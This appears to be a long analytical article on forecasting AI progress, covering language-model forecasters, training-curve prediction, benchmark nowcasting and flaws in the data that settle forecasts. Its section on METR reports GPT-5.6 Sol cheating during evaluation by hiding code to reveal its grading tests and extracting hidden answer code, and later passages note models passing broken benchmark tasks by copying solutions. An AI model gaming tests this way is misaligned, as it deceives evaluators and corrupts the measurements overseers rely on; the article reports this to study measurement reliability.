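Each row covers only advances published after that model's training data ends, so the models answered different questions. On multiple-choice questions, all of them beat the 25% expected from guessing, and the newest did best. On yes/no questions, none did much better than guessing. Answering "no" every time would have been right on 57% of the full set, because it contains more altered questions than original ones.

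#### What the yes/no questions measure

The poor yes/no scores probably reflect the questions as well as the models. On a random subset of 500 advances, Wu and colleagues also gave models web search, first limited to pages from before the end of their training data and then without a limit. GPT-5.4 had these scores on the 123 advances that came after its training data:

| | No search | Older pages only | Any page |
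|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| Multiple choice | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The date score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the number of months between the forecast and the actual date. It is 1 for the right month and 0.30 for a forecast a year off. Older pages raised GPT-5.4's date score only slightly, which supports the researchers' conclusion that missing background knowledge isn't the main problem. But on yes/no questions, GPT-5.4 scored only 55%, little better than chance, even when it was allowed to look up the answer in the published paper, so its score without search isn't a good measure of forecasting.

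One cause is that an altered question counts as "no" if the abstract doesn't support it, even though it could still be true. For example, one abstract reports that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts. The altered question is whether a method will show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres, a size the abstract doesn't mention. GPT-5.4 found the paper, answered "yes" and was marked wrong.

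The date questions have a different flaw. They cover only advances that had appeared by March 2026, which makes forecasts look late. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of many advances is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months, so she gives 12 months as her median. If the test includes only those that arrived in the first year, none of her forecasts will be early. This selection could explain some of the lateness in the table, although it would be hard to explain GPT-4o's 26 months this way.

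Leaderboard questions avoid the first problem, because a benchmark record either passes a threshold or doesn't. The six models averaged 64% on about 59 yes/no questions classed as AI benchmark questions, compared with 50% on all AI questions. Luck may have helped, since this was the highest average of any AI topic. Many of the results also predate the newer models' training data, so those models may have seen the answers.

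The researchers told the six models that the record on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified was 79.6% in April 2026 and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. The models also expected the record without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, to rise from 56.8% in April to between 59% and 68% in October 2026. Like ForecastBench's questions, these questions about the future are a cleaner test than ones written from published abstracts, because the models can't have already seen the answers.

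### People against GPT-4o

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI advances, giving both the same packets of evidence. The people did better on all three kinds of question. The last three rows below show how models without search did on all the AI questions in the study.

| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 100 advances | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.65 |
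| GPT-4o, same 100 advances | 52.5% | 40.0% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, all AI questions | 54.3% | 45.6% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all AI questions | 60.2% | 76.5% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4, all AI questions | 46.4% | 81.7% | 0.47 |

The people's lead over GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 independent answers from each side, the gap would be about three standard errors on yes/no questions and four on multiple choice.

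Hindsight is a more serious concern. The researchers recruited people after many of the advances had been published and asked them to skip any they recognised. But someone who works in AI can pick up which methods succeeded without remembering a particular paper. If a question asks how developers will make large models cheaper to run, she may favour an approach because she has since seen it widely used. GPT-4o did not have this advantage because its training data end in October 2023. The people's score of 73% is therefore probably higher than it would have been before the advances were published.

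GPT-4o is also a poor stand-in for current systems. The two newer models scored well above the people's 67% on multiple choice, though on a different set of questions. The questions about the 100 advances may have been harder than average, since GPT-4o did worse on them than on all the AI questions in both yes/no and multiple-choice formats, despite having extra evidence. Many of the advances predate the newer models' training cutoffs, so the models may have learned some of the answers. That probably isn't the main reason for their high scores, since GPT-5.4's multiple-choice accuracy across all subjects was only about 4 points lower on advances after its cutoff than on earlier ones.

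Newer models thus seem much better at recognising a promising method, but there is no similar sign that they have caught up at predicting whether or when something will happen. The study also did not test the strongest kind of automated forecaster, which searches repeatedly and combines several models' estimates.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

Language models did better on a narrower task that gave them numerical data to extrapolate from. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 682 real training runs of language models. They showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run and asked it to predict the rest.

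For pretraining and fine-tuning runs, the forecaster received ten numbers, each the average of the measured quantity over 2% of the planned run. This quantity was usually the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as a model learns. For reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using rewards, it was mostly the average reward, and the forecaster received the logged values themselves. Language models also received the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code. They predicted the curve at every 10% of the run from 30% to 100%, with a median and a range for each point.

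The skill scores compare each forecast with a no-change baseline, which assumes the curve stays at its last observed value. For each run, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's average absolute error by the baseline's, then subtract the geometric mean of these ratios from 1. A skill of 0.70 means the typical error was 30% of the baseline's. They compared 11 language models with several kinds of statistical method. Some of these methods fitted a curve to the visible part of the run, some were general models for forecasting any series of numbers, and others had learned from past training runs.

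| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, the best language models were only slightly ahead of LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates learning curves and takes no text input. Their lead was larger on noisy reward curves, where Claude Opus 5's skill rose from 0.33 to 0.43 when it could read about the experiment. But skill varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning, worse than a forecast of no change.

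Every method did worse on the runs shared by the public, largely because their logs were sparse and noisy. The researchers thinned the other logs to a similar density and added comparable noise. This raised the error of the best smooth curve fitted in hindsight almost to the level of the public runs, so more careful forecasting can't make up for the missing measurements.

Memorisation doesn't explain the good results. On 129 runs created after the models' training cutoffs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a skill of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN. A conventional statistical model trained on other runs' curves did about as well, at 0.76. Most of the 129 runs had smooth pretraining losses, which are the easiest to extrapolate.

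#### What helps beyond the curve

Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the three most similar past runs from a database of 1,726 cut its error on loss curves by 39%. A numerical method given the same three runs did equally well, with a skill of 0.82 against GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.80, so the gain came from the examples, not the language model's ability to interpret them. Letting models run code and search the literature helped much less and cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer.

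Language models had a clearer advantage when something was due to change later in the run. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and froze one component partway through half of the runs, after the first 20% that forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs where only one run had the freeze. Picking the run that was ahead at the cutoff was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. All 36 pairs tested the same change, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

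No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Even when only 2% of the run remained before a failure, the two best models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These results apply within a single run, after a fifth of it has finished. A developer could use them to decide which experiments to stop. Someone outside the company usually can't see the first 20% of a frontier model's training and, even with that data, would still have to convert a predicted loss into a benchmark score.

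### Why more context didn't help with research agents

The same study includes a task closer to forecasting benchmark records. A research agent repeatedly changes a piece of work, such as a program, tests it and keeps the best version. Zhao and colleagues showed forecasters the first 5% to 20% of an agent's run and asked how high its best score would get. The table covers 47 tasks from eight public collections (46 for Claude Opus 5).

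| Forecaster, using only the curve | Skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.11 | −0.45 to 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.14 |
| LC-PFN | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.06 |

All three intervals include zero, so none of the forecasters did clearly better or worse than assuming the best score would not change. Adding the task description, the agent's settings and notes on the test raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27% (95% interval 18% to 41%). Adding the same information made no clear difference for Claude Opus 5.

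The context, such as which model the agent uses and how many hours it has, didn't help because it contained little information about when the agent would next improve. A best-so-far score stays flat for long stretches, with occasional jumps that depend on what the agent tries next. Replacing a run's settings with those of a run on a different task didn't make either model's predictions clearly less accurate.

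The language models also predicted too much progress. In runs where the best score never rose again, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a noticeable gain 81% of the time and Claude Opus 5 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN. The skill scores exclude these runs because the baseline's error is zero, which makes the ratio undefined. The scores therefore overstate how well the language models forecast.

Extra text can make such overestimates worse by suggesting a plausible reason for an effect without showing how large it will be. On 47 of the fine-tuning runs, once Claude Opus 5 was told how many times the model would go through its training data, it predicted 2.7 times the actual fall in loss, usually explaining that the model would memorise the data. Its skill on those runs dropped from 0.57 to 0.01. A similar mechanism might explain GPT-5.6 Sol's larger errors on the agent runs, though this is untested.

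Forecasts improved when the models saw every run on a task together. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then predicted the runs' median final score with a skill of 0.33 and 0.34, the same as a simple statistical baseline. They were better than the baselines at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.69 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. But no method predicted the best final score among the runs clearly better than simply using the current value as the forecast. This result is the most relevant to public benchmarks, because a benchmark record is also the best of many attempts.

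### Estimating scores nobody has measured

Nowcasting is easier than these tasks because the model already exists and only some of its scores are missing. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes two main approaches. One tests a model on a small part of a benchmark and estimates its score on the whole. The other estimates that score from the model's scores on other benchmarks, which requires no new testing.

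The error of the first approach is easy to calculate if someone picks the questions at random. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-question benchmark, and an analyst tries it on 100 of the questions. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) × √(400 / 499) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

An estimate would therefore be off by more than about 9 points roughly one time in twenty. Researchers try to reduce this error by choosing more informative questions. A question that every model answers correctly, for instance, gives almost no information about which model is better.

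The second approach, like Ruan and colleagues' method, relies on the overlap between benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, a method for filling the gaps in an 84-by-133 table of models' public benchmark scores. Two underlying patterns account for most of the variation in the table. In simplified form, if a and b describe a model and u and v describe a benchmark, then

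score ≈ a × u + b × v

Two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, 434 in total, can approximate a table with 11,172 cells. In a hypothetical example, a model's two numbers are a and b, and each benchmark's two numbers are the weights on them. A science test's score is a, and a coding test's score is 0.5a + 0.5b. A model that scores 80 on science and 70 on coding must then have a = 80 and b = 60. If an expensive agent test has weights of 0.3 and 0.6, the model's estimated score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 60, and no one has to run the test to get this estimate.

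BenchPress is unreliable for a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any other model in the table. This seriously limits its use for forecasting, since people most want to know about new models that break the usual pattern. The method also reproduces a benchmark's flaws, because it estimates the score the benchmark would give.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a direct way to measure the error. The researchers hide all but 1 to 15 of a model's results and predict the hidden ones. To represent the frontier well, such a test should hide the newest models' results, because an older model's scores are easier to predict when similar models are already in the table. A similar check by Ho and colleagues on METR's time horizons left about 15% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon unexplained,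 so errors on individual models could still be large.

### Estimating computing capacity from above

Compute nowcasts rely on physical evidence. Epoch AI (2026) uses satellite images and building permits to track the power, computing capacity and construction schedules of large data centres. The images show how far construction has progressed, and the permits can show what a company plans to install.

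Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power supply requires several assumptions. Suppose a site appears able to draw 300 megawatts, and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The site could then run about 150,000 chips. If each chip needs only 1.5 kilowatts, it could run 200,000, a third more. Computing capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second, so a wrong guess about the type of chip adds further error. Satellite images also can't show whether a finished building is full of working chips or whether they have yet to be installed.

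Epoch AI gives no measured error for these estimates in its 2025 impact report. It also says there that the ECI predicts benchmark scores well, but gives no figure. When the report came out in January 2026, Epoch AI had not yet extended the satellite tracking to China, and its plan to do so depended on funding. An estimate of world capacity based on the tracked sites could therefore be too low even if the total for those sites was accurate.

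Checking the estimates would require operators to disclose how many chips they had running on a given date. An announcement of a site's planned capacity wouldn't be enough, because a data centre often opens in stages and may take months to reach full power. This delay also makes the images useful for forecasting, since a half-finished building is unlikely to be running at full capacity a month later.

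## Can the numbers that settle a forecast be trusted?

A skill score depends on the published result as much as on the forecast. If the official count of chips in a data centre is half the true number, a perfect forecast of the true number will look twice as high as it should be. Errors of this size are realistic for AI indicators. One recent model's measured time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending only on how cheating was treated.

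### How to count cheating

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its usual harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

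| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The standard rule gives no credit when a model cheats on a task it might have solved honestly, so it may understate the model's ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a strong model.

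METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment is reasonable for assessing risk, but it can't settle a forecast based on the trend, because it already relies partly on that trend.

The standard rule also depends on detecting cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so a different prompt could change the horizon even under the same rule.

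### A test with too few long tasks

The three results are so far apart partly because METR has too few hard tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

Rearranging METR's curve shows how much a few tasks can matter. If a model solves a share p of tasks of length t, its 50% horizon is

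h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope, β, of about 0.6. With that slope, a model that solves 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours, rising to 33 hours at 70% and 81 hours at 80%. Ten percentage points on 31 tasks is about three tasks. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, so the effect is less direct than this, but a strong model's horizon still depends heavily on a few results.

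Easy tasks can distort the horizon too. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model was credited with more successes. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

METR's March 2026 correction worked the same way. METR's software had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If METR had published a horizon of 15 hours, a 20% cut would have lowered it to 12 hours, and a forecast of 12 hours would have gone from 20% too low to exactly right without any new tests.

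The choice of curve could move the results further. METR found that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of the resulting estimates fall within METR's published intervals, which are very wide. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a January note for METR that many people overstate its precision.

### One forecast of 24 hours, three outcomes

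In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The table shows how her forecast would compare with a no-change forecast if the result for GPT-5.6 Sol settled it, with errors measured on a logarithmic scale. The last column scores a second forecaster, who gave a 70% chance that the horizon would exceed 24 hours.

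| Result | Error of the 24-hour forecast | Skill | Brier score of the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 2.1 times too high | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 71 hours | 3.0 times too low | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Over 270 hours | over 11 times too low | below 0.40 | 0.09 |

Under the standard rule, the 24-hour forecast has its smallest error but also its lowest skill, because a no-change forecast would have been almost as close. The second forecaster does worse than a coin flip under the standard rule but very well under the other two.

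None of the three results falls between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, which were 15 and about 40 hours. Her forecast looks like a miss whichever rule is used, but METR's intervals for the first two results both include her median of 24 hours. The measurement is too imprecise to show whether that median was too high or too low.

The example simplifies the real question, which is about the longest horizon of any model and stays open until December. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours would not be the longest, since METR had already measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

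The treatment of cheating also affects which trend fits best. Extending METR's three doubling times from Claude Opus 4.5 to 26 June, the date of the GPT-5.6 Sol results, gives 11.3 hours for the trend since 2019, 16.5 hours since 2023 and 28.2 hours since 2024. The trend since 2019 matches the standard result almost exactly, while the trend since 2024 is closest to the other two results.

### The software around the model

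ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two top scores for the same model on the same day: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had tested similar changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense old messages instead of losing them.

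ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. OpenAI argues that its own settings better match how people use its models. Both aims are reasonable, but whoever writes a forecast question has to choose one. A forecaster who predicted a top score of 60% would have missed by 2.7 points on the Standard harness and 39.9 on the Provider Adapter, while one who predicted 90% would have missed by 27.3 and 9.9.

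A question's budget limit can matter just as much. Every Standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost at least $26,000, and every Provider Adapter run cost less than $24,000. A $25,000 limit would therefore have excluded all the Standard results, including the 62.7%.

Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, compared the new model's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the older score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

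Even the figures in a single company announcement can change. TNW cites a *Fortune* investigation that found OpenAI had changed five results in its launch post after publication. The FrontierMath score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A forecasting question that relied on that post would have needed to specify the time of day at which to check it.

### Faulty tasks

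Benchmarks can also contain errors that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

These errors complicate one of the most accurate forecasts in AI Digest's survey, a median of 40% on FrontierMath when the outcome was 40.7%. If systems got no credit on the 42% of problems with errors, the highest possible score was 58%, and a system scoring 40.7% had solved about 70% of the sound problems. This is an extreme case, because some systems may have got credit despite the errors. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that the corrections raised scores for all systems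 but left rankings broadly unchanged. The respondents predicted the score on the original test well, but they may have underestimated the systems' mathematical ability.

OpenAI measured the survey's starting score of 24%, while Epoch AI measured the final score of 40.7%. Epoch AI's best score for o3, the starting model, was about 18.7%. The improvement was therefore about 17 points using OpenAI's starting score, but about 22 using Epoch AI's.

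#### SWE-bench Verified

Flawed tasks may help explain why respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a function name that the problem description didn't give, and others checked for features it didn't describe.

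That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. A system that solved all the remaining problems would score about 84%, less than the survey's median forecast of 88%. Earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, so Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems were keeping scores near 80%. OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more plausible.

Models could still score above 84%, because they can sometimes pass a flawed test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on release notes that named a required but unstated parameter. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of the original problems or fixes. The audit doesn't show whether flawed tests lower scores more than memorised answers raise them.

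#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, and software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

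If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. The best system's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

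The true number of broken tasks could be higher, because the detailed reviews covered only tasks the filter had flagged. A forecast that SWE-bench Pro scores would reach 80% within eight months would have been right about the score, but much of that score may not reflect coding ability.

### Results that change and questions that lose their source

Some outcomes change after publication. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score for 2025 as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 60%, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6 and lowered its skill from 0.85 to 0.74. OSWorld's operators also replaced or edited most of the benchmark's tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live information from the web, so the same model could score differently a month later.

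Missing tests caused a different problem for RE-Bench. The survey question covered the original seven tasks, as the Metaculus wording makes explicit, but the winning score of 1.13 covered only five. If the system had averaged 0.61 on the other two, matching the best overall score a year earlier, its score across all seven would have been about 0.98. The skill of the median forecast of 1.1 would then fall from 0.94 to 0.68. The 1.13 could also be too low, because nobody had tested some of the strongest models on RE-Bench by the end of the year.

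A question can also lose the source needed to settle it. On one question, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its rating system, so the organisers left the question unscored. The Metaculus version asked whether OpenAI would report a rating of "High" or above by the end of 2025. Read literally, that version resolves as "no", which would give the 40% forecast a Brier score of 0.16.

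### Missing compute figures

Forecasts that link compute to capability need both measurements for the same models, but Costa's August 2026 audit found both for only seven systems. All 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample had compute estimates but no METR horizon, while most of the closed models had no compute estimate. Developers of closed models disclose less than they used to, so the known compute figures increasingly describe older or open models. Anyone settling a forecast of the largest training run may have to rely on an outside estimate or on a record that omits that run.

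The audit also asks whether scores from an old version of a test can be converted to a new one. For METR's change of tasks in January 2026, Costa fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

Here β is the number of doublings on the new version for each doubling on the old one. Costa estimated it at about 1.2. He calculated that if the true β differed from 1 by 25%, a comparison of only seven systems would find a statistically significant difference about 80% of the time. Such a comparison would usually miss a β of 1.10, and Costa estimates that detecting one reliably would take about 31 systems.

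Even a slope of 1.10 matters for forecasting, because three doublings on the old version would become 3.3 on the new one, and eightfold growth would become almost tenfold. A test that finds no significant difference between two versions is therefore weak evidence that a forecast made on one can be scored on the other. The 80% figure applies only to converting between versions, not to the power to detect a change in the pace of AI progress.

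The audit is a single-author preprint, but its counts are easy to check because the data and code are public. The conversion slope is less certain. It ranges from 1.13 to 1.28 depending on which system is left out, and the method assumes that the old horizons contain no measurement error, although METR's intervals for them are wide.

Costa's sample also relies heavily on one evaluator, METR, which produced 52 of its 71 quantitative results. Those 52 results don't count as 52 independent checks, because a flaw in METR's method could affect many forecasts at once.

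### Writing better questions

Question writers can prevent many of these disputes by naming the exact version of the test, the harness, the budget and the evaluator. For example, a question about the time horizon might be settled by the longest 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1, measured with the corrected method from March 2026 and METR's standard harness and token limits. Detected cheating would count as failure, and the value would come from METR's public page on a stated date, with an archived copy in case the page changes.

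The question also needs a rule for results beyond the test's range. One option is to record any result above 16 hours as "over 16 hours", since a more precise figure would be unreliable, and to score the probability that forecasters gave to that outcome. Cotra's percentiles imply roughly a 75% chance of passing 16 hours, so her Brier score would be about 0.06 if a model passed that mark and 0.56 if none did. This rule wouldn't distinguish 20 hours from 200, but METR's current tasks can't measure that difference reliably.

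A fallback source is useful when the main one disappears or falls behind. METR doesn't test every model, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon. Question writers could name a second evaluator in advance if it uses the same version and rules. If no comparable source exists, they should state whether the organisers will cancel the question or use the last published value.

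If a question specifies one version of a test, evaluators may stop using that version or the best systems may saturate it. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking one question about the current version and another about whichever version the evaluator is using at the deadline. They should score the two separately, because a forecaster who does well on the first and badly on the second may have predicted AI progress correctly but not the change in the test.

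## When does one method stay ahead of another?

A single win is weak evidence that one method is better than another, even when the question has a clear answer. In 2025, a trend line was more accurate than AI Digest's respondents on Cybench but much less accurate on RE-Bench. Which method does better may depend on how far ahead the forecast is, whether growth stays steady, how recent the forecaster's information is and who is forecasting.

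### How far ahead the forecast looks

Over a few months, most of a forecast's error comes from the starting value. Over a year or more, the assumed growth rate matters more. Suppose two forecasters start from the same time horizon. One expects it to double every 89 days and the other every 131 days, which are the paces that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for the periods since 2024 and since 2023. After t days, their forecasts differ by a factor of

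2^(t/89 − t/131)

This is 1.25 after 90 days, 2.5 after a year and 15 after three years.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends about a factor of two on either side of its estimate, and the two forecasts take about nine months to differ by that much. With measurement errors of that size, it would take about 21 independent measurements to distinguish the two doubling times reliably after 90 days, but only two after a year. The real numbers would be higher because METR measures every model on much the same tasks, so the errors are correlated. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, or 106 days, which is between those two doubling times.

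For forecasts of a few months, having the latest value therefore matters more than choosing the right curve. This should suit automated forecasters, which can check every source on the day they forecast. Their record at longer range is thin, since Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved by early 2026 were mostly short-range and on subjects with plenty of data. Human forecasters have a longer record, and in Open Philanthropy's tournament the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were not clearly worse two years out than less than one year out.

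### When growth changes pace

A fitted line predicts too little when growth speeds up and too much when it slows. If a horizon that has doubled every seven months starts doubling every 3.5 months, after seven months it will be twice what the old line predicts, a gap that could still be measurement error.

The reasoning models of late 2024 caused a similar delay. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that, without METR's shortest tasks, growth since 2023 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. METR also suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) notes that this was based on only six data points. Clear confirmation came in January 2026, about 16 months after the first reasoning model. Some of the apparent acceleration came from new tasks, because the doubling time since 2024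 was 109 days on METR's old tasks instead of 89.

There is little sign that people saw the change sooner. AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts a few months after the first reasoning model was released, but their median forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were within four points of a trend forecast from the same winter. In spring 2026, the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute still expected time horizons to double about every seven months, the old pace.

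Ajeya Cotra, a skilled forecaster, raised her forecast substantially in early 2026. In January, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. That implies a doubling every 174 days from the release of Opus 4.5, only slightly faster than the long-run 196 days. The 109-day pace, which METR published two weeks after her forecast, would have given 62 hours. By early March, she expected more than 100 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). That implies a doubling every 92 days or faster, close to METR's fastest estimate.

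She made this change after a single new model, partly because of evidence outside METR's tests, such as AI agents writing a web browser and a C compiler. One model would barely move a line fitted to all the data since 2019. Her case suggests that people can adjust their forecasts after a break in the trend faster than a line fitted to many years of data would shift, but it doesn't suggest that they can predict the break.

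*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it up so cheaply. A line fitted to past data can't account for that argument. If growth slows on schedule, people who accepted the argument will have made more accurate forecasts than those who extended the trend.

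### Before and after o3

AI Digest's survey for 2025 unintentionally tested the value of newer information, because OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. AI Futures Project counts 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it.

The announcement mattered most for FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% below the result before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. These are presumably percentage points, because o3's 24% had already exceeded the earlier median. On that reading, the figures are:

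| FrontierMath | Before o3 | After o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Record at the time | 2% | 24% |
| Median forecast for end-2025 | about 11% | about 51% |
| Error (result: 40.7%) | about 30 points | about 10 points |
| Error of a no-change forecast | 38.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Skill | about 0.22 | about 0.40 |

The later respondents' error was a third as large as the earlier respondents'. But someone who knew o3's score and expected no further progress all year would also have beaten the earlier respondents by a wide margin. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing o3's score rather than from better judgment about what would happen next.

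For the other benchmarks, it is possible to work out roughly which group was closer. Binksmith and colleagues report that answers after the announcement were generally more bullish, and the combined median must lie between the medians of the two groups. If the later answers were higher on every benchmark, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Benchmark | Combined median | Result | Closer group |
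|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | After o3 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | After o3, unless its median was above 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Before o3, unless its median was below 74% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | Unclear |

On Cybench, for example, the earlier median was at most 62%, which was at least 20 points too low. The later median could not have been further off, because it would have had to exceed 102%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same optimism probably made the later forecasts worse, because the combined median was already too high.

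The leaderboard also suggests that later respondents had an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project came 41st overall and eighth among those who answered before o3 was announced, so the top 41 included 6% of the early forecasters (8 of 138) and 12% of the later ones (33 of 275). Cotra still came third with answers she registered a week before the announcement.

This was not a controlled experiment. Different kinds of people may have answered early and late, and the organisers updated some of the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. But a rise of about 40 points on FrontierMath is hard to explain without o3.

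Forecasting later can also make one forecaster look more skilled than another. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025, and AI Futures Project puts the actual figure at about $20 billion. The survey's median forecast for three companies combined was about half the actual total. But *AI 2027* came out more than two months after the survey closed, so its forecasters had more recent information.

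### Near the top of a benchmark

All methods give similar forecasts once scores approach 100%. On the S-curve used for benchmark scores, a one-unit increase in the input raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. The same disagreement about the next model's capability could therefore put two forecasters 23 points apart on a hard benchmark and 3 points apart on an easy one.

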